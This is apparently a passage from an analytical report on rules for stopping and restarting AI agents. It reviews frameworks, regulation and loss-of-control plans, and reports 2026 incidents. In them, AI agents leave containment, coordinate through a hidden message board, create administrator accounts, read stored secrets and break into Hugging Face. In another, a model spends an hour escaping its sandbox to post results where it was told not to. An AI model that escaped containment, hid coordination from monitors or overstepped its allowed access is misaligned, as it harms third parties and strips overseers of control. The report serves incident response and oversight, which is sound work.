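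Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Whether or not this argument holds for new models, it is a weak reason to keep running an agent that may be compromised. A competitor gains almost nothing when a company suspends one agent for an hour, so a developer could promise to do that regardless of what its rivals did.

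A company can also stop without a rule. Anthropic states that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company put off the first stage of training from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

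The 14-day wait would do well on the tests because anyone inside the company can count the days, but the possible extension would not do well because only Anthropic can tell whether it is satisfied. Both govern when work on a model may begin. Amodei (2026) announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and writes there that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", a condition that a stop rule would have to define.

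The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is also mainly about releasing models. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions, and the company reviews a written safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. For some levels, it reviews large internal deployments too. The framework also considers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. This possibility is a good reason to keep the off switch out of the model's reach, but it doesn't help an operator decide when to use the switch.

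Release rules are still useful to operators because they may keep the most dangerous models off the market. But an agent that passes every release test can be compromised later, for example by reading a hostile email.

### Guidance from Australia, Japan and the Five Eyes

Governments have written more about agents already in use. In guidance published in May 2026, ASD and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend monitoring that triggers "alerts or pauses" when an agent behaves unusually, limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and tested procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromise. The agencies leave each organisation to decide what counts as unusual, how long a task may run and how quickly anyone must respond. Their readers range from defence contractors to hospitals, so a single number would have been wrong for most of them, but the agencies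 could still have told each organisation to choose its own.

The agencies recommend that organisations configure agents to stop by default in uncertain scenarios and refer the matter to a person. This works for an agent that cannot read a smudged invoice, because the agent can recognise that it is unsure. But an agent that has accepted a thief's instructions may not be uncertain. The default in a stop rule therefore has to depend on whether staff or an independent monitor have doubts.

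Australia has gone further for its own public service. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. The addendum is meant to let authorised staff "pause or stop system activity if risks emerge". The agency says government bodies must set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, map the switches to operational controls and make sure auditors can check the fail-safes. They must also document escalation pathways and allow people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

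The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum also has a long list of things to monitor, including drifting goals, unauthorised use of tools, poisoned memory, conflicts between agents and heavy computer use. But it doesn't connect any of them to the kill switch. A department could comply by having a working switch and monitoring dashboards, without agreeing which readings mean that someone should use the switch.

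The introduction to the Digital Transformation Agency's addendum recommends kill switches and rollback to halt agents rapidly and restore the last known safe state, and refers readers to a requirement headed "Shut down the AI system". But that requirement is about retiring a system permanently. The agency's *Statement 41* calls for "systematically shutting down and wiping servers", along with storage and network components, and the addendum adds removing or reusing each agent's memory and logs. Staff who followed these steps during a suspected compromise could erase the best record of what had happened. Departments must keep their compliance records, but those may not include the text that steered the agent.

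Japan's AI Safety Institute is the most explicit about what remains to be done. Its January 2026 document presents a concept and leaves detailed procedures for later. Future work includes a common protocol that would specify what to stop and isolate in an incident and how to recover. For the longer term, the institute envisions an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest effective containment. Such a judge could be much faster than a person, but it would read some of the same hostile text as the agent it was judging. An operator would therefore need a way to stop the agent that did not depend on the judge.

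In one of the institute's invented cases, an attacker plants an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and its call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the bad version, the company learns of this from social media, and returns overwhelm its warehouse. In the good version, monitoring detects the altered text and switches to a backup list. But monitoring can miss a well-written change. A stop rule could add a cruder safeguard, for instance by barring the AI from discussing refunds once it has promised more than 20 free returns in an hour. Staff could apply this rule without knowing that the list had been altered.

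The institute ends by asking whether the executive responsible for AI understands the risks, sees the need for monitoring and control, appreciates the role of suppliers, accepts that incident response needs resources and has envisioned how to respond. An executive could answer yes to all five questions without knowing who could switch off the call-centre AI at a weekend.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes a duty to stop, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that buys lettuce would probably not be classed as high-risk.

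Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The safe-state requirement is valuable because it rules out a button that would cut the power to a cooling pump. The article leaves the decision to press the button to the people in charge.

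Article 26 comes closest to stating when to stop. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It need not wait for proof. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The crews on Tartan and Claymore did not think they had that authority.

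The duty is less specific than the wholesaler's better rule. Two managers could disagree for days about whether they have a reason for concern, and "without undue delay" is as vague as "as soon as practicable". The duty also covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so Article 26 might not require a company to suspend an agent that a thief was using to empty the company's bank account.

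Article 20 similarly requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to consider that it breaks the Act's requirements. "Immediately" is a stronger word, but disabling is only one of four options, and a provider may prefer to issue a correction while the system keeps running.

The firm deadlines in the EU AI Act, set out in Article 73, are for reporting. A provider must tell the authorities about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suspending the agent and revoking its keys should be compatible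 with this rule, but retraining the model before reporting might not be.

All four articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves Articles 14, 20 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The package does not postpone Article 73, but it does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. Because Article 73 covers only those systems, it will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

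### Plans for a loss of control

A few researchers have planned for much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 responses, such as isolating one system or triggering an automatic kill switch, affect at most one data centre. Class 1 responses disrupt wider infrastructure, for instance by shutting down a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could cut billions of people off from medical care, food and water.

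Within each class, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalation for an AI that is working against people. Circuit breakers act automatically and are quick to reset, like the rules that halt a falling stock market. Escalation is a series of deliberate steps, with more senior people authorising each one. Every step stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is over. If an attacker or a fault disables a circuit breaker, the system should disconnect. Likewise, a broken alarm at the wholesaler should be a reason to hold payments.

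His framework details what to shut down but deliberately leaves out detection and verification. Officials would therefore have a set of escalating responses without being told what evidence justifies moving from one to the next. For Class 2 he asks for "extremely high-confidence verification", but concedes in a footnote that such confidence may be hard to obtain quickly.

By the wholesaler's formula, requiring near certainty makes sense only if the shutdown would do almost as much harm as the threat. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control permanently, which he would presumably consider far worse than a blackout. But a false alarm would do enormous harm, and nobody has the experience to tell a 1 percent risk of such an event from a risk of one in a million. Requiring strong evidence is a reasonable protection against bad estimates, but the ladder then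 needs lower rungs that officials can use while they are still unsure.

RAND, a research institute, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took other approaches in 2025. Gruetzemacher describes one RAND framework, by Somani and colleagues, as focused on readiness and on coordination among the many organisations involved. In another RAND paper, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline the institutions it would need. In Apollo's playbook, Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of lost control. They concentrate on the limits people can set beforehand on where they use an AI system, what it is able to do there and what permissions it has.

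For an ordinary company, Apollo's approach is the most useful of the three, because a dependency map already records an agent's permissions and the company can reduce them right away. RAND's work matters more to governments, and Gruetzemacher's to whoever would have to order a network shutdown. The three could be combined, with RAND's institutions making the decision, Apollo's restrictions giving them time to make it, and Gruetzemacher's classes setting out what to cut, but they would still need a trigger for acting.

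AI control protocols are ways of using a model safely even if it may be working against its operator. Research on them generally measures how well monitoring and restrictions work, and seldom specifies events that require a shutdown.

### How the published rules do on the seven tests

The table shows how well each document works as a rule for stopping an agent that is already at work. It leaves out Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks because they were written for a different decision.

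| Published rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Default | Person | Scope | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 30-minute rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| ASD and partners | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Digital Transformation Agency | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
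| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

OpenAI's rule is the only one with a deadline, and none has a published threshold. Some of these judgements are debatable. OpenAI's rule meets the trigger criterion because a page from the monitoring system is a definite event, although outsiders do not know what causes a page. Article 26 meets the default criterion because a reason for concern is enough to require suspension.

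Companies may have a good reason to keep thresholds private, since a thief could stay just below a published one and an AI model could learn it from its training data. They may also have better rules than they publish. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why the published rules lack deadlines. Publishing that staff have 30 minutes to clear an alert would give a thief little help, and it would let customers know how long a suspect agent might keep running.

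An operator can build a decent rule from parts of this published guidance. The wholesaler's better rule already has a deadline and a default like OpenAI's, and the drills that ASD recommends. The wholesaler could add the Japanese institute's preference for stopping the smallest affected part, at least for the first 15 minutes, and Gruetzemacher's principle that a failed safeguard should disconnect the agent. It has to set the numbers from its own map and losses.

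The wholesaler also has to allow for its vendor's rule on pausing the model. If the vendor pauses it because of an alarm at another customer, the wholesaler's agent will stop without anyone at the wholesaler deciding that it should. The manager should ask the vendor what would make it pause the model, how much warning she would get and whom she could call at night. If the vendor won't answer, she should assume that the agent could stop at any moment in December and have the clerks ready to take over.

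## Deciding when to restart

Once the wholesaler has shut its agent down, the manager has to decide when to switch it back on. If she restarts it too early, the compromise may return, as it did when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026 before it understood the wider problem. Waiting too long prolongs a shutdown the company no longer needs, and each extra day does more harm than the last. The clerks have 20 late payments at the end of the seventh working day and 350 by the end of the tenth.

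She can compare the two errors one day at a time. Let p be the chance that the agent is still compromised, L the loss if it restarts in that state, and c the cost of another day without it. Let f be the chance that another day's work would find and remove the fault, if there is one. Staying stopped is worthwhile if:

p·f·L > c

Suppose the £200,000 shutdown covers five working days, so c is £40,000 a day. After the inconclusive phone calls, p is about 15 percent. With an even chance of finding any real fault, the first day of investigation is worth about £750,000, far more than it costs, so she should wait. Later days are worth less, because the investigators have already ruled out the most likely causes. Once another day is worth less than £40,000, she should restart, even though some doubt remains.

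### Rebuilding the agent

The investigators first try to find the cause. If they can't, they try to work out which components, accounts and dates the compromise could have involved. The earliest possible date is especially useful because it determines which backups are safe. The intruder behind the Drift thefts had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March 2025, five months before the thefts, so a backup from July would have been made after the break-in.

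Next, the IT contractor replaces every credential the agent held or could have read, including passwords pasted into emails. He gives the new credentials only to the rebuilt agent, because a planted instruction could make the old agent send them to the thief.

The contractor then rebuilds the agent's model files, tools, instructions and memory from trusted copies, and compares their hashes with ones the wholesaler saved earlier. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so the check misses any file that was already compromised by then. If the wholesaler rents its model, the contractor cannot inspect the model files and has to ask the vendor which version is running and what has changed.

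Rebuilding works best against tampering. If a hostile email steered the agent, the company also has to block that route or show that the agent now ignores such emails. If the agent disobeyed its instructions on its own, the company has to change the model, the instructions or the agent's powers.

The agent may also have made changes elsewhere. The dependency map lists places to look, such as the supplier file, scheduled payments, email forwarding rules and notes that other agents read. Staff should compare each with a record that the agent could not edit.

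### Repairs that leave something behind

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey of 683 papers, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing the item that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that item. If the bank rejects a payment to a thief, it has blocked an event. If the contractor deletes a false account number from the agent's memory, he has repaired an item. But the agent may already have copied the number into the supplier file and written itself a rule to pay that supplier early. Until someone corrects the file and the rule too, the next payment may still go to the thief.

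The survey found much more research on blocking harmful actions than on repairing what an agent derived from bad information. It also notes that one successful attack proves a weakness, but proving recovery requires checking everywhere the bad information could resurface. Whoever reports that an agent has recovered should therefore list what they repaired and tested, and what they could not inspect.

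*MemSecBench* (2026) suggests that repairing an agent's memory is difficult even when researchers know something is wrong with it. The study tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Repairs removed the planted content in 86.3 percent of successfully poisoned cases, but harmless memories survived intact in only 62.5 percent.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tests a more selective method, which traces what an agent derived from a faulty memory and redoes only the affected work. It recovered the right answer immediately in 85.3 percent of cases and preserved every harmless memory. The strongest rival method, in which a language model judged what to repair, recovered the right answer immediately in 77.3 percent. But the error came back in 26.6 percent of cases with the selective method, compared with 12.1 percent with the rival, which redid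 more work. Both methods also started from a diagnosis of which memories were faulty, and a company may not have one.

The wholesaler can avoid most of this difficulty by discarding the agent's memory, once investigators have a copy, and starting again from the original contracts and the bank's records. The agent will forget that one dairy always delivers late on Mondays, but that is a minor loss. The choice would be harder for a company whose agent holds years of irreplaceable notes.

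### Why restoring a checkpoint can fail

Restoring an agent from last Friday's checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent, to undo a compromise can cause repeated payments and other problems. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 12 systems that save checkpoints and tested five of them. Two of the five, LangGraph and CrewAI, save the agent's conversation and progress but not the files it works on. Hermes and Cline mainly save files, and E2B saves a whole virtual computer.

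The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system, 1,735 runs in all, and used four AI agents to look for failures. The first agent carried out the task and recorded what happened. The second worked out which later steps relied on which earlier facts, and the third flagged places where returning to an earlier checkpoint could break that dependency. The fourth restored a randomly chosen checkpoint to see whether the failure occurred. The table gives the number of runs with each kind of confirmed failure. Many runs had more than one kind.

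| What goes wrong | Runs affected | What it could look like at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | 1,166 (67%) | Friday's supplier file comes back, but the agent keeps this week's notes |
| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | 489 (28%) | The saved notes are from Friday and the saved file is from Thursday |
| The outside world has changed since | 198 (11%) | A supplier has closed the account that the agent remembers |
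| The agent does something different the second time | 1,174 (68%) | A spot check of ten invoices misses the false one it caught before |
| The agent loses its record of something it did | 40 (2%) | It pays an invoice again |

The first kind of failure can defeat a safety check. Suppose a clerk corrects a false account number in the supplier file, and the agent compares the file with the protected copy and notes that it is clean. The contractor then restores an older version of the file, which still contains the false number. The agent's memory is not part of the checkpoint, so the agent keeps its note and trusts a file that nobody has checked. Nobody has forged anything, and the restore worked as designed. The remedy is to discard every recorded check and approval after a restore and repeat them.

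The researchers counted any failure that could change a task's outcome, so these percentages are not rates of successful attack. But they also exploited all 30 of the confirmed failures they sampled, assuming an attacker had already slipped malicious instructions into the agent's work. That assumption is reasonable for an agent just shut down on suspicion of compromise.

The 2 percent figure for lost records is probably far too low for an agent that pays suppliers, because most of the benchmark tasks never touched an outside service. Wu and colleagues also built 96 workflows that did, with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each between the action and the record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first, because it could repeat something it had already done, and in 93 when it made the record first, because it could skip something it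 had never done. Changing the order doesn't help. The wholesaler would do better to give each payment a unique reference and have the bank refuse to accept the same reference twice.

E2B saves the files and the running programs together, so it had no failures of the first two kinds, but it had some of the other three.

After a compromise, the checkpoint may also be compromised. Wu and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the checkpoints, but a checkpoint saved on Friday will still contain a hostile email the agent read on Thursday. A checkpoint from before the compromise may not exist, since Hermes, for example, keeps at most 20 per project by default. Checkpoints are useful for recovering lost work, but a company that suspects a compromise should rebuild the agent from copies it has checked.

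### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the pause and restart of a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and was testing in limited internal use. The model was so persistent that it sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this sort of behaviour, and the company paused access.

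Before restarting, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added the monitor that can pause a session. The monitor evaluates the whole sequence of actions because each step can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and this was harmless partly because the command happened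 to time out.

The company restored limited access and kept monitoring. Its first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and it has since tuned them to interrupt less. Several weeks after the restart, it reported no serious circumvention.

A replay can show that a new safeguard catches a failure that has already happened, but it is much weaker evidence about new failures. Even with old failures, OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the reason may be only that the model did not attempt the action again. A small number of replays also leaves the monitor's reliability uncertain. If a company replayed 20 incidents, the agent misbehaved in all of them and the monitor caught every one, the monitor could still be missing about 14 percent of such incidents.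 If the agent misbehaved in only ten of the replays, the figure would be 26 percent. OpenAI did not publish its numbers.

In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the pause but objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without reducing its tendency to make them. He adds that OpenAI did not explain how the safeguards would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The first objection is only partly fair, because OpenAI did retrain the model. But OpenAI's one example of the retraining, better memory for instructions, would not stop a model that remembers a restriction and works around it anyway. The second objection is stronger, because a replay cannot show whether the safeguards would catch unanticipated behaviour.

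The wholesaler can run its own replay by disconnecting the rebuilt agent from the bank and giving it last month's emails, including the suspicious ones. Someone who did not work on the repair should add a few hostile emails that the agent has never seen.

### Restoring powers in stages

Since no test will settle whether the agent is compromised, its powers should be restored gradually. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. The wholesaler could lift its earlier partial stops in stages, first restoring the powers that could do the least damage.

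| Stage | What the agent may do | Most that a thief could take in a day | Stop again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | Propose orders and payments, which staff carry out | Nothing, if staff check each one | It proposes an account that is not in the protected copy |
| Three days | Place orders | Nothing directly, though false orders waste stock | It orders from a new supplier or far above the usual amount |
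| One week | Pay known accounts, up to £50,000 a day in total | £50,000 | A supplier reports a missing payment |
| One month | Pay known accounts, up to £1.5 million a day | £1.5 million | Any one of these signs appears, or the detector raises an alarm |

These triggers are stricter than the wholesaler's usual ones because the agent is more likely than usual to be compromised. On an ordinary day, a sign that is 20 times as likely to appear if the agent is compromised as if it isn't would raise the probability of a compromise from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. If the probability at the restart is 3.5 percent, the same sign would raise it to 42 percent.

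Staff should release the backlog of invoices in small batches. After ten working days, the clerks would be 1,100 invoices behind the agent's normal schedule. If the agent tried to pay them all on its first morning back, it would set off any detector that monitors payment volume, and a thief's payments would be easy to miss among the rest.

Before each stage, the company should also check that it can still stop the agent. In September 2026, an OpenAI model being tested reached the internet through a gap in its network restrictions. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. At £417,000 an hour, a delay that long would cost the wholesaler just over £1 million.

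Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own defences. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that for this red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. A company that tests only the fault it has just repaired would miss such flaws.

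### When nobody finds a cause

Suppose the wholesaler's contractor carries out a search that would find four out of five real causes, and he finds nothing. The probability that the agent is compromised falls from 15 percent to about 3.5 percent. If another day of searching has a 10 percent chance of finding a cause he missed, it is worth about £35,000. That is slightly less than the £40,000 it costs, so the manager should restart.

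Her decision is easier if the agent comes back with fewer powers. Under the wholesaler's partial stop, L falls from £10 million to £2 million, and another day of searching is worth only £7,000. The partial stop costs £20,000 in staff time and late orders, but it cuts the expected loss from restarting from about £350,000 to £70,000. The contractor can keep searching while the agent works.

He should still replace the credentials and every component, because he can do that without knowing which one was at fault. The model may still have misbehaved unprompted, so the limits on the agent's powers should stay until the company has a good reason to lift them. A few quiet weeks are not enough, because a thief may be waiting for December. If the clerks are coping well and c is small, the manager can also leave the agent off. Either way, she should record the cause as unknown and keep the evidence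 to compare with the next alarm.

### Who should approve a restart

One person should be able to stop the agent, but two should have to approve a restart. At the wholesaler, these could be the purchasing manager, who wants the agent back, and the finance manager, who would be accountable for a theft. The contractor supplies the evidence but should not approve his own repairs. The vendor's assurance should not be enough either. Salesforce, for example, kept Drift disconnected even after it had reconnected Salesloft's other products.

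It also helps if someone who didn't make the repairs repeats the tests. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, that it had patched all the monitoring gaps they found that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Fear of blame can discourage people from restarting an agent, just as it discourages them from stopping one. If the compromise returns, everyone will know who approved the restart, but nobody in particular is blamed for another day of shutdown, even though it costs £40,000. The two approvers should therefore meet every day of the shutdown and write down why they are extending it. When they approve a restart, they should record what the contractor rebuilt, what he could not check, which powers the agent gets back and what would make them stop it again.

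Other people may later find something the approvers missed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends letting users, operators and auditors challenge a recovery and reopen it. If a supplier phones a week after the restart to say its payment went to the wrong account, the duty buyer should be able to suspend payments at once, without first persuading the two people who approved the restart that they were wrong.

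## OpenAI's decisions to continue, stop and restart in summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI left the environment built to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Before and after the break-in, OpenAI's staff let the agents carry on, stopped them, restarted them and stopped them again. OpenAI's technical report dates these decisions, some to the minute, so outsiders can compare each one with what staff knew at the time. All times below are in UTC unless stated otherwise.

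| Date in 2026 | What responders knew | What they chose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were leaving one another notes on Artifactory, an internal software server, and moving through the network | To let the test continue | The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July |
| 5 July | The agents had gained administrator control of the server | To take it offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it | A rebuilt server was running by the next morning |
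| 7 July | They had closed the hole they knew about | To resume hacking tests | Agents were back on the internet within about a day |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, because no alarm had reached them | No decision | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Something was making unusual calls to the system that manages access rights | To stop the tests, then block them and cut off network access | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and announced it on 21 July |
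| 23–29 July | An internal research model had driven the break-in | To shut down the model and its relatives | One more copy turned up on 29 July |
| August | A coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | To pause some training for two weeks and hold back the largest run | Training resumed, then stopped again in September |

Several of these events happened at bad times. The first alert came on a Saturday, the server failed on the Fourth of July, and the break-in began on a Saturday. The alert on Sunday 19 July came at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

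### Letting the test continue

The on-call staff who investigated the port sweep on 27 June correctly traced it to the hacking test. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but staff could see that they were communicating. The agents were clearly not keeping to their operator's limits, so p in the wholesaler's formula was close to 1. L, the harm they could do, was uncertain.

There were decent reasons to think L was small. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their capabilities. The agents had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI describes the July break-in as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so the on-call staff had no precedent.

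When p is close to 1, a stop is worthwhile if it costs less than the average harm it prevents. OpenAI has published neither figure. Suppose stopping the test for a day would have cost $1 million, and a break-in at another company would do $20 million of harm. Staff should then have stopped the test if they thought more than 1 in 20 such episodes would end in a break-in. A sensible person who knew only what the alert had revealed could have put the share above or below 1 in 20.

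In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. It is unclear whether the on-call staff had heard about this. Anyone who knew both facts would have struggled to put the odds below one in 20.

On the evening of 26 June, the agents had given themselves two administrator accounts on Artifactory. A short check of the server's list of administrators would probably have revealed these accounts and could have settled the matter.

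Failing to tell anyone was a worse mistake than failing to stop. The leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and telling them would have taken a phone call. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, considers this by far the biggest failure of the affair. OpenAI says agents can misbehave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That is believable, since NIST's guide has a similar gap, but it is only a partial excuse, because security teams have long treated unexplained movement through a network as a warning sign, whatever its cause.

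Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI gave two different verdicts on the same day. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying blog post it wrote that they "should have". For 27 June, "should" is the fairer word if the response meant is warning senior staff, but it is harder to justify if the response meant is stopping completely.

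OpenAI's arrangements that Saturday would have done poorly on the seven tests of a stop rule. The company had an observable trigger and somebody on call, but it mentions no threshold, deadline or default in its account. It continued the test because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping.

However, stopping it might not have prevented the break-in. Eight days later, OpenAI had much stronger evidence and did stop the agents, but it resumed testing within two days.

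### Repairing the server but not the agents

The decision on 5 July was easy because Artifactory had been out of action since late the day before, so keeping it offline caused almost no extra disruption. When S is close to zero, even weak evidence justifies a stop, and this evidence was strong. Responders saved the server's storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. They had a rebuilt server running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

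OpenAI responded quickly and carefully to the hacked server, but its own agents had done the hacking, and it was about to give them access to the new server. The research model that later drove the break-in had trained while the message board existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Repairing the server did not change that habit.

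OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Under the rule for restarts, waiting another day is worthwhile if p·f·L is greater than c, the cost of the day. With the same invented figures, OpenAI should have waited if p·f was above 5 percent. The agents had already taken over the server once, so 30 percent seems a modest estimate of p, the chance that they would get out again. The saved storage probably contained their notes, and colleagues already knew about the message board, so f, the chance that another day's work would find and fix the problem, might have been 50 percent. That makes p·f 15 percent, three times the threshold.

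The leaders responsible for the response would have chosen lower figures because they had not heard about the message board. Given what they knew, the restart was hasty but understandable. It is much harder to defend given what OpenAI as a company knew, which is the better standard for judging its procedures.

Some criticism holds even if the leaders are judged only by what they knew at the time. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams calls the failure to add monitoring at this point "nothing short of negligence". He is right that agents that have just taken over a server need closer watching when they return to it, though he is relying on OpenAI's own account and may not know everything the team considered. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on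 many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. Extending them to the tests would have used more computing power but would not have kept the tests on hold.

OpenAI could also have restarted on a smaller scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the new round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Starting with a few hundred would have given the agents far fewer chances to find a way out and tell one another about it.

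Restoring the models' safeguards would have been a less attractive option because it would have partly defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found, however, that its ordinary production setup can reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An operator whose agent does ordinary work would seldom have a similar reason to leave safeguards off.

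By six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

### The break-in and the next alert

OpenAI made no decision during the break-in because it did not know about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to use Artifactory only to fetch software, and their traffic had brought the same server down a week earlier. Even a crude limit on how much they could write to it might have served as a trigger, though staff would have had to set it high enough for thousands of agents to use the server normally.

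Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the incident on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

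The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on 19 July. It was about agents in the hacking test attacking OpenAI's own systems, and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created another administrator account.

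That was too long to investigate with the tests still running. Responders knew that agents had taken over Artifactory two weeks earlier, and the new alert involved access rights connected with the same service. Suppose they saw a 50% chance that the agents were out of control, expected a check to clear well-behaved agents half the time, and thought out-of-control agents could do $1 million of harm an hour. If a needless stop would again have cost $1 million, the longest check worth making would have been half an hour. If OpenAI had classed the alert as a likely violation of a critical security boundary and paged the right teams at once, its later 30-minute rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The early hour in San Francisco may explain part of the delay.

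Once responders had begun, they widened the stop quickly. They ended the running tests and blocked new ones. On 20 July, after finding the link to Hugging Face, they cut research workloads off from outside networks. OpenAI also paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code in its research clusters or use tools to reach the internet. The Co-op had also restricted access in stages, but its staff started on the evening of the first alert.

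Ending the tests did not remove the access the agents had created. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests. They found and removed 22 such accounts in all.

### Finding every copy of the model

OpenAI first moved to stop the test, and took several more days to deal with the model. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked away the files needed to run it. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day staff found and shut down another copy from the same family, which was handling only a little traffic.

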